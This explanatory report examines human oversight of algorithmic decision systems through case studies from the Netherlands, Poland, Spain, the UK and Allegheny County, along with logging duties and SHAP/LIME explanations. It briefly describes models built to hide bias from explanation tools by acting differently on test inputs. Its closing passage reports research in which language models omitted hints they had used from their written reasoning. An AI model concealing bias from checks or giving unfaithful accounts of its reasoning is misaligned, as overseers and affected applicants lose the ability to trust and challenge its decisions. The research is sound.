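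Practice with explanations may not help either. In The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, researchers describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. They acknowledge that oversight sometimes succeeds, as when child welfare staff corrected an algorithm's mistaken advice.

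The form of a model's output can matter more than an explanation of it. *Just Following AI Orders* reports an experiment in which clinicians and members of the public decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health emergency. Their decisions were unbiased without advice, but when a biased model told them what to do, they chose the police more often if the case involved an African-American man. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* reports that decisions stayed unbiased when people instead saw a flag that appeared only if the model predicted a risk of violence. A bank might therefore do better to show its loan officer "18% risk" than "refuse", though a result from emergency calls may not apply to loans.

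Explanations seem most useful when they make the output easy to check. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants in total found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. An explanation that says "missed payments increased the risk" gives the loan officer little to check. Showing the two phone bills next to the name on the account would let the officer find the error in seconds.

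## What deployed systems show

Unlike the researchers in those experiments, a benefits office or police force usually doesn't know which of a system's outputs are wrong, so the easiest thing for it to measure is how often its staff depart from them. In two well-known systems, one for unemployed people in Poland and one for victims of domestic violence in Spain, staff did so in about 5% of cases or fewer. Dutch officials who checked families' childcare benefits never saw the system's output, so they could not depart from it.

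Some of these systems don't use machine learning. The Polish one added up points from a questionnaire, and the UK Home Office describes one of its tools as a set of fixed rules. The AI Act might not cover them, but checking a result is much the same task however the computer produced it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of childcare. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax authority's benefits office ran it. The office pays provisional amounts during the year and settles the final amount later, so a mistake in a claim can leave a household with a large debt.

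From April 2013 to November 2019, the office used a risk model to choose which new claims and changes to check by hand. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, describes the model. Staff had fitted the model to thousands of earlier claims that officials had found correct or incorrect. It gave weight to features that often went with mistakes, such as a long distance between home and nursery or a small contribution by the parents. Each month it scored every draft decision on childcare and rent benefits from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

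The office then checked as many of the highest-scoring claims as its staff could handle that month. The cut-off therefore depended on staffing, and a claim that escaped a check in a busy month might have been checked in a quiet one. A check could delay the first payment on a new claim by one to several months. Families who already received the benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. Between 2014 and 2019, officials checked about 79,000 people whom the model had selected, according to a second letter, Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022).

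#### What the officials saw

The officials who checked these claims did not know a claim's score or why the model had picked it. They compared each claim with the legal requirements and asked the family for documents if something looked wrong. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) treats the officials' lack of information as a central failure of oversight.

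Hiding the score kept it from swaying officials, but it also kept them from seeing what had made a claim look risky. Suppose a parent had entered the distance to the nursery as 100 kilometres instead of 10. An official who saw that entry marked as the main reason could have resolved it with one phone call. Without that information, the official had to go through the whole claim, and the family had to prove everything.

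The share of selected claims that these officials went on to pay as requested would be the nearest equivalent to an override rate, since it makes little sense to ask how often they overrode the model.

#### Why families could not answer

Families could not answer the suspicion because the official handling the claim didn't know what it was. They received only a request for documents. The ministry admits that it wrongly reduced the benefit when families didn't send the documents or the office failed to record them properly. It also admits that the office lost evidence. Parents described sending the same papers repeatedly without learning which one was missing, and some who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out.

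Until the end of 2019, an official could stop the benefit and reclaim all of it if a family had failed to pay a small part of its own contribution. In a hypothetical case, a family receives €9,000 towards childcare that costs €10,000 and has to pay the other €1,000 itself. If the family has proof of paying only €800, the office could demand the whole €9,000 back because €200 is unaccounted for.

In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

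#### Nationality in the model

The model included an indicator for whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Someone with Dutch and Moroccan nationality scored the same as someone with only Dutch nationality, but having no Dutch nationality raised the score. The ministry said that staff had included the indicator partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians and partly because they had seen more mistakes in claims from non-Dutch applicants.

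In July 2020, the data protection authority found that the benefits office had broken data protection law in three ways, as members of parliament recalled in Tweede Kamer (2020). The office had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities for years after it should have deleted them. It had also used nationality in its risk model and to search for organised fraud, and the authority found both uses discriminatory. In a decision of 25 November 2021, the authority imposed a fine of €2.75 million (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021).

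Amnesty International describes a discriminatory loop in which the model learned from its own selections and flagged non-Dutch people more and more. The ministry says instead that the nationality indicator lost weight as the model received more examples of correct claims from non-Dutch applicants. The office dropped the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018 and from the rent model after April 2019. But the ministry later found another indicator linked to nationality, the age of a person's citizen service number, which staff had used to estimate how long someone had lived in the country. The people officials checked were still disproportionately single, poor and non-Dutch. Some of this imbalance would occur even with a fair model, because people with low incomes receive the largest benefits, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

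The model was only one cause of the affair. Many families lost their benefits after investigations into entire childminding agencies, and the strict recovery rules could ruin a family regardless of how the office had found the mistake. But these investigations were not clearly separate from the model. In December 2021, the ministry told parliament that they did not use it. In April 2022, the ministry corrected this, because a screening team that helped to start such investigations had received the risk scores. The office had also used scores to select addresses for joint inspections and in work on terrorist financing.

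The office stopped using the model in November 2019 because it needed its staff to handle objections and complaints. It formally ended the model's use in July 2020 because the model did not comply with the GDPR. In May 2026, NL Times reported that a commission had urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

### Poland's profiles for unemployed people

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to sort every unemployed person into one of three profiles. The first was for people who supposedly needed little help. People in the second could apply for the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. People in the third kept their health insurance without having to look for work, but in practice had almost no access to employment programmes.

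The software scored people's answers to 24 questions, and a higher score supposedly meant that a person was harder to employ. People with more than 22 points went into the second profile, and those with more than 59 went into the third. Women received one extra point, so a man with 59 points could apply for a training course, while a woman who gave the same answers had 60 and could not. Registering mainly to obtain health insurance added four points, although the law entitled unemployed people to that insurance.

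A counsellor asked the questions, chose the answers from fixed lists and saw the resulting profile. The counsellor could change the profile, but AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that this happened in just under 1 in 100 cases in early statistics and in less than 4% of cases in later data. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider the results in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. The ministry's manual also required a detailed justification for departing from the computer's result, which the Constitutional Tribunal criticised for having no basis in the legislation (Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r* (2018)).

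Unemployed people learned very little about their profiling. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and the possible answers because it worried that people would manipulate the result. Anyone who refused profiling lost their registration as unemployed. The Tribunal accepted that there was no separate appeal against a profile, but complained that the rules did not make clear whether a person could ask for a new profile.

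#### Why staff agreed with a tool they disliked

It is hard to believe that the override rate was low because the tool was nearly always right. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied the statistical model and adjusted the formula to fit prior assumptions. An internal ministry report shows one of these assumptions, a target of putting about 60% of unemployed people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others.

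The staff did not seem to trust the tool either. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted to change the system. Counsellors accepted its results anyway, which fits the explanation about time and supervisors much better than it fits confidence in the software.

The official rate also missed some disagreement. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) describes counsellors who treated the computer as the final decision-maker and others who adjusted the profile to what the person wanted. A counsellor who thought someone needed training could pick different answers until the software returned the second profile. The record would then show agreement with the output, although the counsellor had in effect overridden it by changing the input. This may have helped the person, but it made the same tool work differently from office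 to office.

*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) groups the influences on these counsellors into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Awareness of automation bias, the reviewer's problem that Article 14 names, would have addressed only a small part of these influences. Poland abolished the system in 2019, after the national audit office had found the profiling discriminatory and the Tribunal had ruled that only an act of parliament could determine which data the system used.

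### Domestic violence risk in Spain

Spanish police have used software called VioGén since 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the case, and the software returns a risk level, which guides how much protection the police offer. The officer can raise the level if the evidence suggests greater danger.

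Officials said that police accept the VioGén risk score about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The audit firm Eticas gives the same figure in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, but The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the firm had only limited data. The Interior Ministry had not taken up the firm's offer of a free, confidential audit, so Eticas (2024) examined the system from outside, with help from a foundation that works with survivors. Only 35% of the women in its study knew their risk score.

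The firm also observed that officers raised the score less often when they felt overworked, according to the summary in the AI Incident Database. This is more informative than the 95% figure because the software doesn't become more accurate when officers are tired. If the cases were similar, some women probably received a lower level than a rested officer would have given them. The sample was not representative, so the finding needs checking against police records.

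#### What the deaths show about the scores

The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had a risk score of negligible or low. Most deaths can occur among women with low scores even when the scores distinguish levels of risk well, so this count alone doesn't show that the scores were worthless or that officers should have overridden them. For example, if 90,000 women had negligible or low scores and 55 of them were killed, while 10,000 had higher scores and 43 of them were killed, the risk would be about 0.06% in the first group and 0.43% in the second, or seven times as high.

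To judge the officers, an investigator would need to know what was in each of the 55 files at the time. An attentive officer could have raised the level if a woman had told the police about a threat that the questionnaire did not cover, but closer review might have changed nothing if the file held no sign of danger beyond what the software already counted.

The Interior Ministry says that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm. Outcomes are hard to interpret because the score affects how much protection a woman receives. If a woman rated at high risk comes to no harm, the score may have been wrong or the extra protection may have worked.

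There is still little independent evidence on VioGén. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* calls its performance figures reasonable, but much of the published research comes from people who worked on the tool. The ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in early 2025 and removed the "negligible" risk level, so the lowest score a woman can now receive is "low". Figures on overrides in the old version may not apply to the new one.

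### The Home Office and immigration cases

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case staff should take up next and what action to consider. The UK information regulator's *Decision notice* (ICO, 2024) sets out the Home Office's description of the tool. Staff accept or reject each recommendation, and accepting one has no effect until they enter the action in the main casework system. The Home Office says it sets no targets for acceptance and encourages staff to reject recommendations they consider inappropriate. It checks a random sample of the data and rules once a year.

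The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training material after a year of requests. In *Automating the hostile environment*, it reports that staff must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. EIN, an immigration law site, adds that staff must tick boxes about their reasons for rejecting. Encouraging staff to reject recommendations is unlikely to achieve much if every rejection takes longer than an acceptance and other cases are waiting.

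There is no known public figure for how often staff reject these recommendations. Migrants don't learn that the tool has processed their data, according to Privacy International, so someone whose file contains the wrong immigration status has no reason to suspect that the error has moved them up a list.

Privacy International and the Home Office disagree about how much the IPIC tool matters. Privacy International says the training material refers to deportations and bail conditions. The Home Office replies that IPIC only recommends which case to deal with, not whether to grant or refuse anything, and the regulator accepted this. Both accounts could be true. In the Dutch case, the model also only selected claims and officials made every decision, but being selected exposed families to delay and strict checks that others avoided.

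The regulator also let the Home Office withhold parts of the material because people could use them to make their cases look unimportant. The requester objected that knowing what a tool recommends does not reveal how to manipulate it. That objection is convincing for the types of recommendation but weaker for the detailed filters. In August 2025, Privacy International (2025) complained to the same regulator that IPIC and a second tool, used for reviewing electronic tags, lack adequate human review. No ruling seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

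#### Summaries by language models

The Home Office has also tested large language models in asylum cases. In April 2025, it published an evaluation of a tool that summarises applicants' interview transcripts for the officials who decide their claims. The tool saved about 23 minutes per case. About 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed those summaries from the pilot.

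An override rate can't measure oversight of a summarization tool, because a summary contains no recommendation to reject. Suppose an applicant mentions on page 30 of a transcript that the police came back to the house a second time, and the summary leaves this out. An official who relies on the summary never learns of the visit. Reading the whole transcript could reveal the omission, but would take up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

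The applicant would need both the transcript and the summary to show that an omission had affected the decision. Outsiders may struggle even to learn how well such tools work. In June 2026, the regulator upheld the Home Office's refusal to release information about its evaluation of pilot AI tools for asylum applications (ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026)).

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

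The best evidence that staff can catch a model's mistakes in real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, staff investigate by default and need a supervisor's approval not to.

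For a time, a software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some of its inputs and display wrong scores. The fault was unplanned, but it created something like an experiment in how staff respond to errors when handling real families' cases. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later recalculated the correct scores and report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

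The staff had information that the model did not use. They had heard the call, so they knew the allegation, what the caller had seen and how urgent it sounded. They could also look up the family's history in the county's records, from which the tool drew its data. If the fault left earlier reports about a family out of the calculation, the score might fall, but staff could still read those reports and compare them with the score. A Dutch official looking at a flagged claim could not make this kind of comparison because the official had no score, and neither can a loan officer who sees only "18%" without the inputs.

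The result shows that staff departed more often from wrong scores, but it does not show that their final decisions protected children better. The county's staff were also used to making these decisions without the tool, and people trained entirely with it might be less able to do so.

A later study by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Under the tool alone, the county would have investigated reports about Black and white children at rates 20 percentage points apart. The staff reduced this gap to 9 points. This shows that they were doing more than copying the score, although it doesn't prove that each changed decision was right.

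The Associated Press reported in 2022 that the county did not let the families or their lawyers see the scores. Staff can therefore review a tool's output well while the people affected have almost no opportunity to challenge it. The county has since replaced the original model, so the finding describes an earlier version.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose two offices each handle 1,000 cases with a model, and staff in both override it 20 times, a rate of 2%. In the first office, the model is wrong in 20 cases. Staff correct 18 of them and reverse two correct outputs, which leaves four errors. In the second, the model is wrong in 200 cases. Staff correct 16 and reverse four correct outputs, which leaves 188 errors. The override rates are identical, even though staff catch 90% of the model's errors in the first office and only 8% in the second.

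The override rate is *c* × *e* + *r* × (1 − *e*), where *e* is again the model's error rate, *c* is the share of wrong outputs that staff reverse, and *r* is the share of right outputs they reverse. The override rate alone is not enough to work out these three unknowns. A high rate doesn't prove that staff catch errors any more than a low one does, because they may be reversing right outputs.

The override rate is more useful once somebody has measured the model's error rate separately. Staff cannot have corrected more wrong outputs than they overrode, so the share of errors they caught can be no larger than the override rate divided by the error rate. If an audit finds that 10% of outputs are wrong and staff override only 1%, they have caught at most one error in ten. Even this calculation is difficult for the Polish tool, because its designers never established what a correct profile would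 be.

| System | What is known about overrides | Data that would show whether review worked |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | Officials saw no output to override | How many selected claims were correct, compared with claims chosen at random |
| Polish profiling | Just under 1% at first, later below 4% | Changes that counsellors made to the answers before accepting a profile |
| VioGén | About 5%, all to a higher risk level | What the files contained when women later suffered violence, and whether officers had raised the score |
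| IPIC | No known public figure | Rejection rates, and a second check of accepted recommendations |
| Allegheny | Staff departed more often from wrong scores | Whether the changed decisions were better for the children |

The Dutch comparison may be possible, since the benefits office also checked some randomly selected claims while it was using the model.

The most direct evidence would be how often reviewers overrode outputs that later proved wrong. Suppose the nurse's bank discovers that 50 applications contained another customer's debts, and that its officers had overridden the score in five of them. The officers caught 10% of these errors, whatever their override rate for all applications. As with planted errors, the bank would also have to count the correct scores they overrode.

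However, the mistakes that come to light are not a random sample, because they come mainly from people who complained. Appeal statistics have the same weakness. A better method is to have experienced staff review the documents in a random sample of files, including many where the officer agreed with the model, without seeing the model's output or the first decision. Where the reviewers disagree with the first decision, somebody has to find out why, because the reviewers can be wrong too. This costs far more than counting overrides, but a bank could do it with a few hundred files a year.

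Green (2022) would require public agencies to produce empirical evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* recommends that they keep assessing it afterwards. Both seem necessary, since a pilot would not have revealed how Spanish officers' judgement changes in an overworked police station. Either assessment requires records of the input, the original output, any changes to the data and the time spent on the file, so an office that stores only "accepted" or "rejected" can't do it later.

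## Whether a decision can be reconstructed and explained

An office can review an old decision by reading what it recorded at the time, or by running the old input through the old model again to see whether the output is the same. Rerunning the model is a good check on the record. If the bank's stored model now returns 16% instead of 18% for the nurse's stored data, the record lacks something that affected the result.

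### What the bank has to keep

| Record | In the nurse's case | What is hard to establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input as the model received it | Income, rent, dependants and two missed phone bills | Whether the data were wrong |
| Model version and settings | The model the bank used that day | Whether a rerun tests the same model |
| Output | 18% | Whether the officer followed the model |
| Pass mark | 15% | How close the case was |
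| What the reviewer saw | The score, without the phone bills beside it | Whether the officer could have noticed the mistake |
| What the reviewer did, and why | Confirmed the refusal and gave no reason | Whether anyone considered the promotion letter |

The model's input is easy to get wrong because it may differ from the form the applicant filled in. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a credit model from 32,581 public records of loan applications. Almost 10% of the records had no interest rate, so their software filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar applications. For those applicants, the interest rate is blank in the file, but the model received a number. A bank that keeps only the file may be unable to recover that number, and an applicant who never saw the estimate can't dispute it.

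A version number is weak evidence of which model the bank used, since somebody can change a setting without changing the number. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) computed a digital fingerprint of a model's rules and values before and after an experiment to show that the model had stayed the same. A bank could store a fingerprint like this with each decision to identify the model it used. It would also have to keep a working copy of the model, because a model can't be recreated from its fingerprint.

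Correcting an error can destroy the evidence of it. If the nurse complains and the credit agency overwrites the two phone bills, her file will no longer show the error, and the bank may have no proof of what the model received in the spring. The bank should therefore keep the old values, marked as wrong, beside the new ones. The nurse can also use Article 18 of the GDPR to ask an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim.

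### What the logging rules require

Article 12 of the AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs are meant to help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after the sale, and support the deployer's monitoring of the system in use. The article does not list helping someone challenge a decision as a purpose.

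The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, not for systems used in credit, hiring or benefits decisions. Biometric identification logs must record when each use started and ended, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. If a stadium wrongly matched a visitor with a banned fan, the logs would include the image and identify the staff who confirmed the match.

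A provider could still read the three purposes as requiring logs of the inputs and outputs of individual cases, because the risks they cover include risks to fundamental rights, and discrimination is hard to detect without those records. But a provider that reads them more narrowly might log only errors, restarts and daily totals, and it would be difficult to point to words in Article 12 that require more. The article also does not clearly require a record of the loan officer's reasons.

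Under Article 26(6), as reproduced by the European Commission, deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The nurse's bank must keep them as part of its documentation under financial services law, so its retention period depends on that law. An employer has no such rules and may well keep its logs for only six months.

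Six months is long enough for many first objections to arrive. In the Netherlands, someone refused a benefit normally has six weeks to object. In Germany, a rejected job applicant usually has two months to claim compensation for discrimination. A deployer that receives an objection within the six months knows it should save the file.

Reaching a court takes longer. A Dutch authority that uses an advisory committee has twelve weeks to decide on an objection, counted from the end of the six-week period for filing one, and the person then has six weeks to appeal to a court. Without extensions, that adds up to 24 weeks, or about five and a half months.

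People can still bring damages claims years after the logs have been deleted. The usual limitation period in Germany is three years, starting at the end of the year in which the claim arose and the person learned of it. If a company misused a customer's data in March 2028 and the customer found out that summer, the customer could sue until the end of 2031. The company might have deleted the logs after six months, in September 2028. It could defend the deletion because the GDPR prohibits keeping personal data longer than necessary. A retention period linked to the time limits for legal claims would be easier to justify than a flat six months.

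### When the provider holds the evidence

Article 86 makes the deployer responsible for the explanation, but a deployer that uses an online service may never have had a copy of the model. Jankov and Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), write that companies often log the inputs and outputs of an AI service but leave out the model version, thresholds and later processing that shaped the result. Suppliers also update or replace the models they host, so a bank could accurately record the nurse's data and the 18% and still be unable to find out which model produced that figure.

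The AI Act only partly closes this gap. The deployer must keep the logs it controls, and Article 19 places a similar duty on the provider. Between them, they may have all the logs for six months. But Article 86 does not expressly require the provider to help the deployer explain a decision.

Hiring systems built on language models can involve an additional company, the model's developer. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, written with staff from an Italian bank, examines a system whose provider uses another developer's general-purpose model. The provider is responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements, but the model's developer holds much of the technical information. The employer relies on the provider to understand the system, and a rejected applicant relies in turn on the employer.

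Deployers can address some of this in their contracts with suppliers. A bank could insist that the supplier attach the model version to every output, announce updates and keep old versions for several years. A small employer with a standard subscription is much less likely to get these terms. If the supplier processes personal data on the employer's behalf, the GDPR requires the supplier to help the employer answer access requests, but this help may not cover thresholds or model settings.

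### How software explains an output

Even with a complete record, somebody has to explain how the input led to the output. Two common methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each item of input contributed to the output. Both are post-hoc methods, meaning that separate software produces the explanation after the model has returned its output.

SHAP compares a model's output for one person with its average output for a reference group and divides the difference among the inputs. It starts with values from the reference group and replaces them one at a time with the person's own, in different orders. An input's contribution is the average change in the output when its value is replaced, taken over all the orders, although in practice the software usually tries only a sample of them.

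Suppose the nurse's bank uses a single typical applicant as the reference and divides the input into two parts, the missed phone bills and everything else. The model then returns these results:

| Input | Default risk |
|---|---|
| Typical applicant | 6% |
| Typical applicant with two missed bills | 8% |
| The nurse's other data with no missed bills | 11% |
| The nurse's full input | 18% |

The missed bills add two percentage points if SHAP includes them first (from 6% to 8%) and seven if it includes them last (from 11% to 18%), for an average of 4.5. The nurse's other data add five points if included first and ten if included last, for an average of 7.5. The two contributions sum to 12 points, the difference between 6% and 18%.

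A bank that reported only the largest contribution would cite the nurse's other data, which are accurate. Yet removing the phone bills would lower the risk to 11% and get the nurse the loan. The ranking also depends on how the bank groups the data. If it listed income, rent and dependants separately and each contributed 2.5 points, the phone bills would rank first.

LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula describes the model only near the person's data, so the explanation depends on how wide a range around that data LIME covers.

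For example, suppose the model returns a risk of 11% with no missed bills, 17% with one, 18% with two, 19% with three and 20% with four. A straight line through the results for one to three bills rises by one percentage point per bill, so someone who relied on it would expect a risk of 16% without the nurse's two missed bills, which is still a refusal. A line through all five results, weighted equally, rises by two points per bill and gives 13%, which is a pass but still higher than the 11% the model returns.

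A counterfactual explanation avoids this error because the software runs the model on the changed input and reports the result. But the software may pick a change unrelated to any mistake in the data, as it could for applicant A. To catch such mistakes, Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show applicants their records and ask whether the records are correct.

### How much explanations vary

Patel tested SHAP and LIME on a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The model stayed the same, but the software replaced each person's age with the middle of an age band before the model received it. In one version with three bands, the model treated everyone under 41 as about 29.

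Depending on the bands, this changed the predicted class for between 0.8% and 5.8% of the 120 people in the test. Between 45% and 94% kept the same predicted class, but the contribution that SHAP assigned to their age shifted by more than almost all the changes that came from rerunning SHAP on the original data. The order of the most important features barely changed, so a letter that listed only the main reasons might have stayed the same.

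Patel points out that SHAP is not the only cause, because the age bands change the model's inputs for both the person and the reference group. To reproduce an old explanation, a deployer would have to keep its rules for preparing the data as well as the model.

LIME's explanations also vary because it makes its altered copies at random. In Patel's experiment, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated explanations of the same case. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) also reports higher stability scores for SHAP. A deployer can make a LIME explanation repeatable by storing the number that starts the random process, but another starting number might have produced a different explanation.

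The two methods can also disagree. In Pratama and Tseng's credit study, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features, but their rankings agreed so weakly that the agreement could be due to chance. The eight shared features are also only about two more than expected by chance, because two random lists of ten from the model's 17 features would share about six.

Pratama and Tseng also found that income raised the estimated risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the other half, which they treat as a sign of instability. This criticism of SHAP seems too harsh. A high income should lower an applicant's estimated risk and a low income should raise it, so a near-even split could simply reflect the applicants' incomes.

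A stable explanation can still misdescribe the model. How closely an explanation matches the model, which researchers call fidelity, is hard to confirm. In Patel's tests, the usual measure of how well LIME's formula fits the model stayed almost constant while the contributions changed. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024) derives requirements for explanations from several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability. It finds that these areas call for different properties and that existing methods don't fully satisfy any of them, particularly on correctness and on estimating how reliable an explanation is. In a white paper, Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI, 2025) similarly questions whether these methods are reliable enough for official assessments and consumer protection.

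A lender could avoid the problem by using a model simple enough to interpret directly, such as the three-item scorecard. *Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) describes explanations taken directly from such a model as truthful by design. Lenders resist this because complex models usually predict better, but the gain from adding more complexity can be small. Pratama and Tseng's combination of five models missed only six fewer defaults, out of 1,422, than a well-tuned random forest, which is itself hard to interpret.

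### Explanations from an interested party

Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues argued in 2022 that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. A lender, for example, can be as selective with SHAP and LIME as with counterfactuals. Explanations can be produced in many reasonable ways, often with no agreement on which is correct, so the lender can choose a convenient one without saying anything false.

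The scorecard from the earlier example shows how much room there is. Applicant A scored 544, with one missed payment, 24 months at the same address and 40% of available credit in use. SHAP multiplies each weight in such a formula by the difference between A and the reference group. The lender could compare A with all its applicants or only with young ones:

| Reference group | Average missed payments | Average months at address | Average credit use | Average score |
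|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.2 | 60 | 30% | 633 |
| Young applicants | 0.1 | 20 | 50% | 589 |

Compared with all applicants, A loses 48 points for the missed payment, 36 for the short time at the address and 5 for credit use. Compared with young applicants, A loses 54 points for the missed payment but gains 4 for the address and 5 for credit use. Both accounts are correct. If A argued that the scorecard penalises people who have recently moved, the second account would make the argument look baseless.

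Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. SHAP and LIME explain a model by running it on artificial inputs, some of which describe people who are unlikely to exist. Patel cites work by Slack and colleagues showing that someone can exploit this to hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. The model can produce fair results on the artificial inputs but unfair ones for real applicants. An authority that checked only the explanations would miss the bias, so it would need to test the model on real cases.

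Honest lenders could reduce the room for choice by fixing the method, its settings and the reference group before making any decisions. An outside auditor could approve these choices.

### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

Post-hoc explanations can raise suspicion, but Freiesleben and colleagues argue that even a correct one can't show that the decision under challenge was wrong. Suppose LIME reveals that asking for a larger loan lowers an applicant's estimated risk. That looks like a mistake, and in this invented case it is:

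| Loan requested | True default risk | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 17% | 19% |
| €15,000 | 18% | 18% |
| €20,000 | 19% | 17% |

The model has the relationship backwards, but its estimate for the applicant who asked for €15,000 is exactly right. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a conflict between LIME and a correct intuition shows only that the model is inaccurate *somewhere* near the applicant, and it shows this only if LIME's formula fits the model closely enough. The intuition may also be wrong, since a very high income might go with irregular self-employment and a greater risk of default.

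They reach a slightly stronger conclusion about Anchors, which finds a set of facts sufficient to keep the model's decision the same in most similar cases. If those facts conflict with a sound reason for the opposite decision, and enough similar cases fit both the facts and the reason, the model must have decided some similar case wrongly, though not necessarily the applicant's. They consider methods based on Shapley values, such as SHAP, even less suitable, because these rely heavily on the model's results for people unlike the applicant.

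*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc explanations cannot support a genuine challenge because they have no formal relationship to the reasoning behind the output. That seems too strong, because SHAP's contributions sum to the difference between the output and the average output on the reference data, and a counterfactual is a fact about what the model returns for a changed input. But no explanation method can supply outside evidence, such as the bank statement that proves A paid on time.

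*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) also uses credit scoring to criticise technical explanations for consumers, but accepts that consumers should get a rationale for the decision. A clear rationale would help an applicant who couldn't understand a list of contributions, but it wouldn't help A, whose input was false.

### When a language model produces the output

Large language models make reconstruction harder because the input includes more than the applicant's data. When an employer uses one to score CVs, the model also receives a prompt, which contains written instructions for judging candidates. It may also receive retrieved documents, such as the job description or internal hiring guidance. The employer should save the text of these documents and not just a link, because if someone later edits the linked page, the link no longer shows what text the model received.

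The CV can also change before it reaches the model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes a first stage in which software extracts information from the applicant's document, and notes that this is difficult because CV layouts vary so much. If the software misses a column listing the applicant's qualifications, the model's input will lack them even though they appear in the employer's copy of the CV.

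The same input can also produce different outputs. Language models often choose each word partly at random, and outputs may still vary when this randomness is turned off. In 2025, Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. They traced the differences to the way servers group requests, which changes with demand and slightly alters the calculations. After they rewrote the code responsible, all 1,000 answers were identical. A provider can therefore make outputs reproducible, but an employer that rents a model online usually can't do so alone.

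Suppose a model rejects a particular CV in 40% of runs and accepts it in 60%. If the employer reruns it three times during an appeal, there is a 94% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.4³). Neither an acceptance nor another rejection would prove whether the original rejection was sound. The employer needs the stored output to know what the model originally produced, and many reruns to estimate how much the result depended on chance.

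#### Reasons written by the model

A language model can write a fluent explanation of why it rejected a job candidate, but the explanation may leave out factors that affected the decision. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, models answered multiple-choice questions that contained hints. Among the cases where a model used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from assessing job applications.

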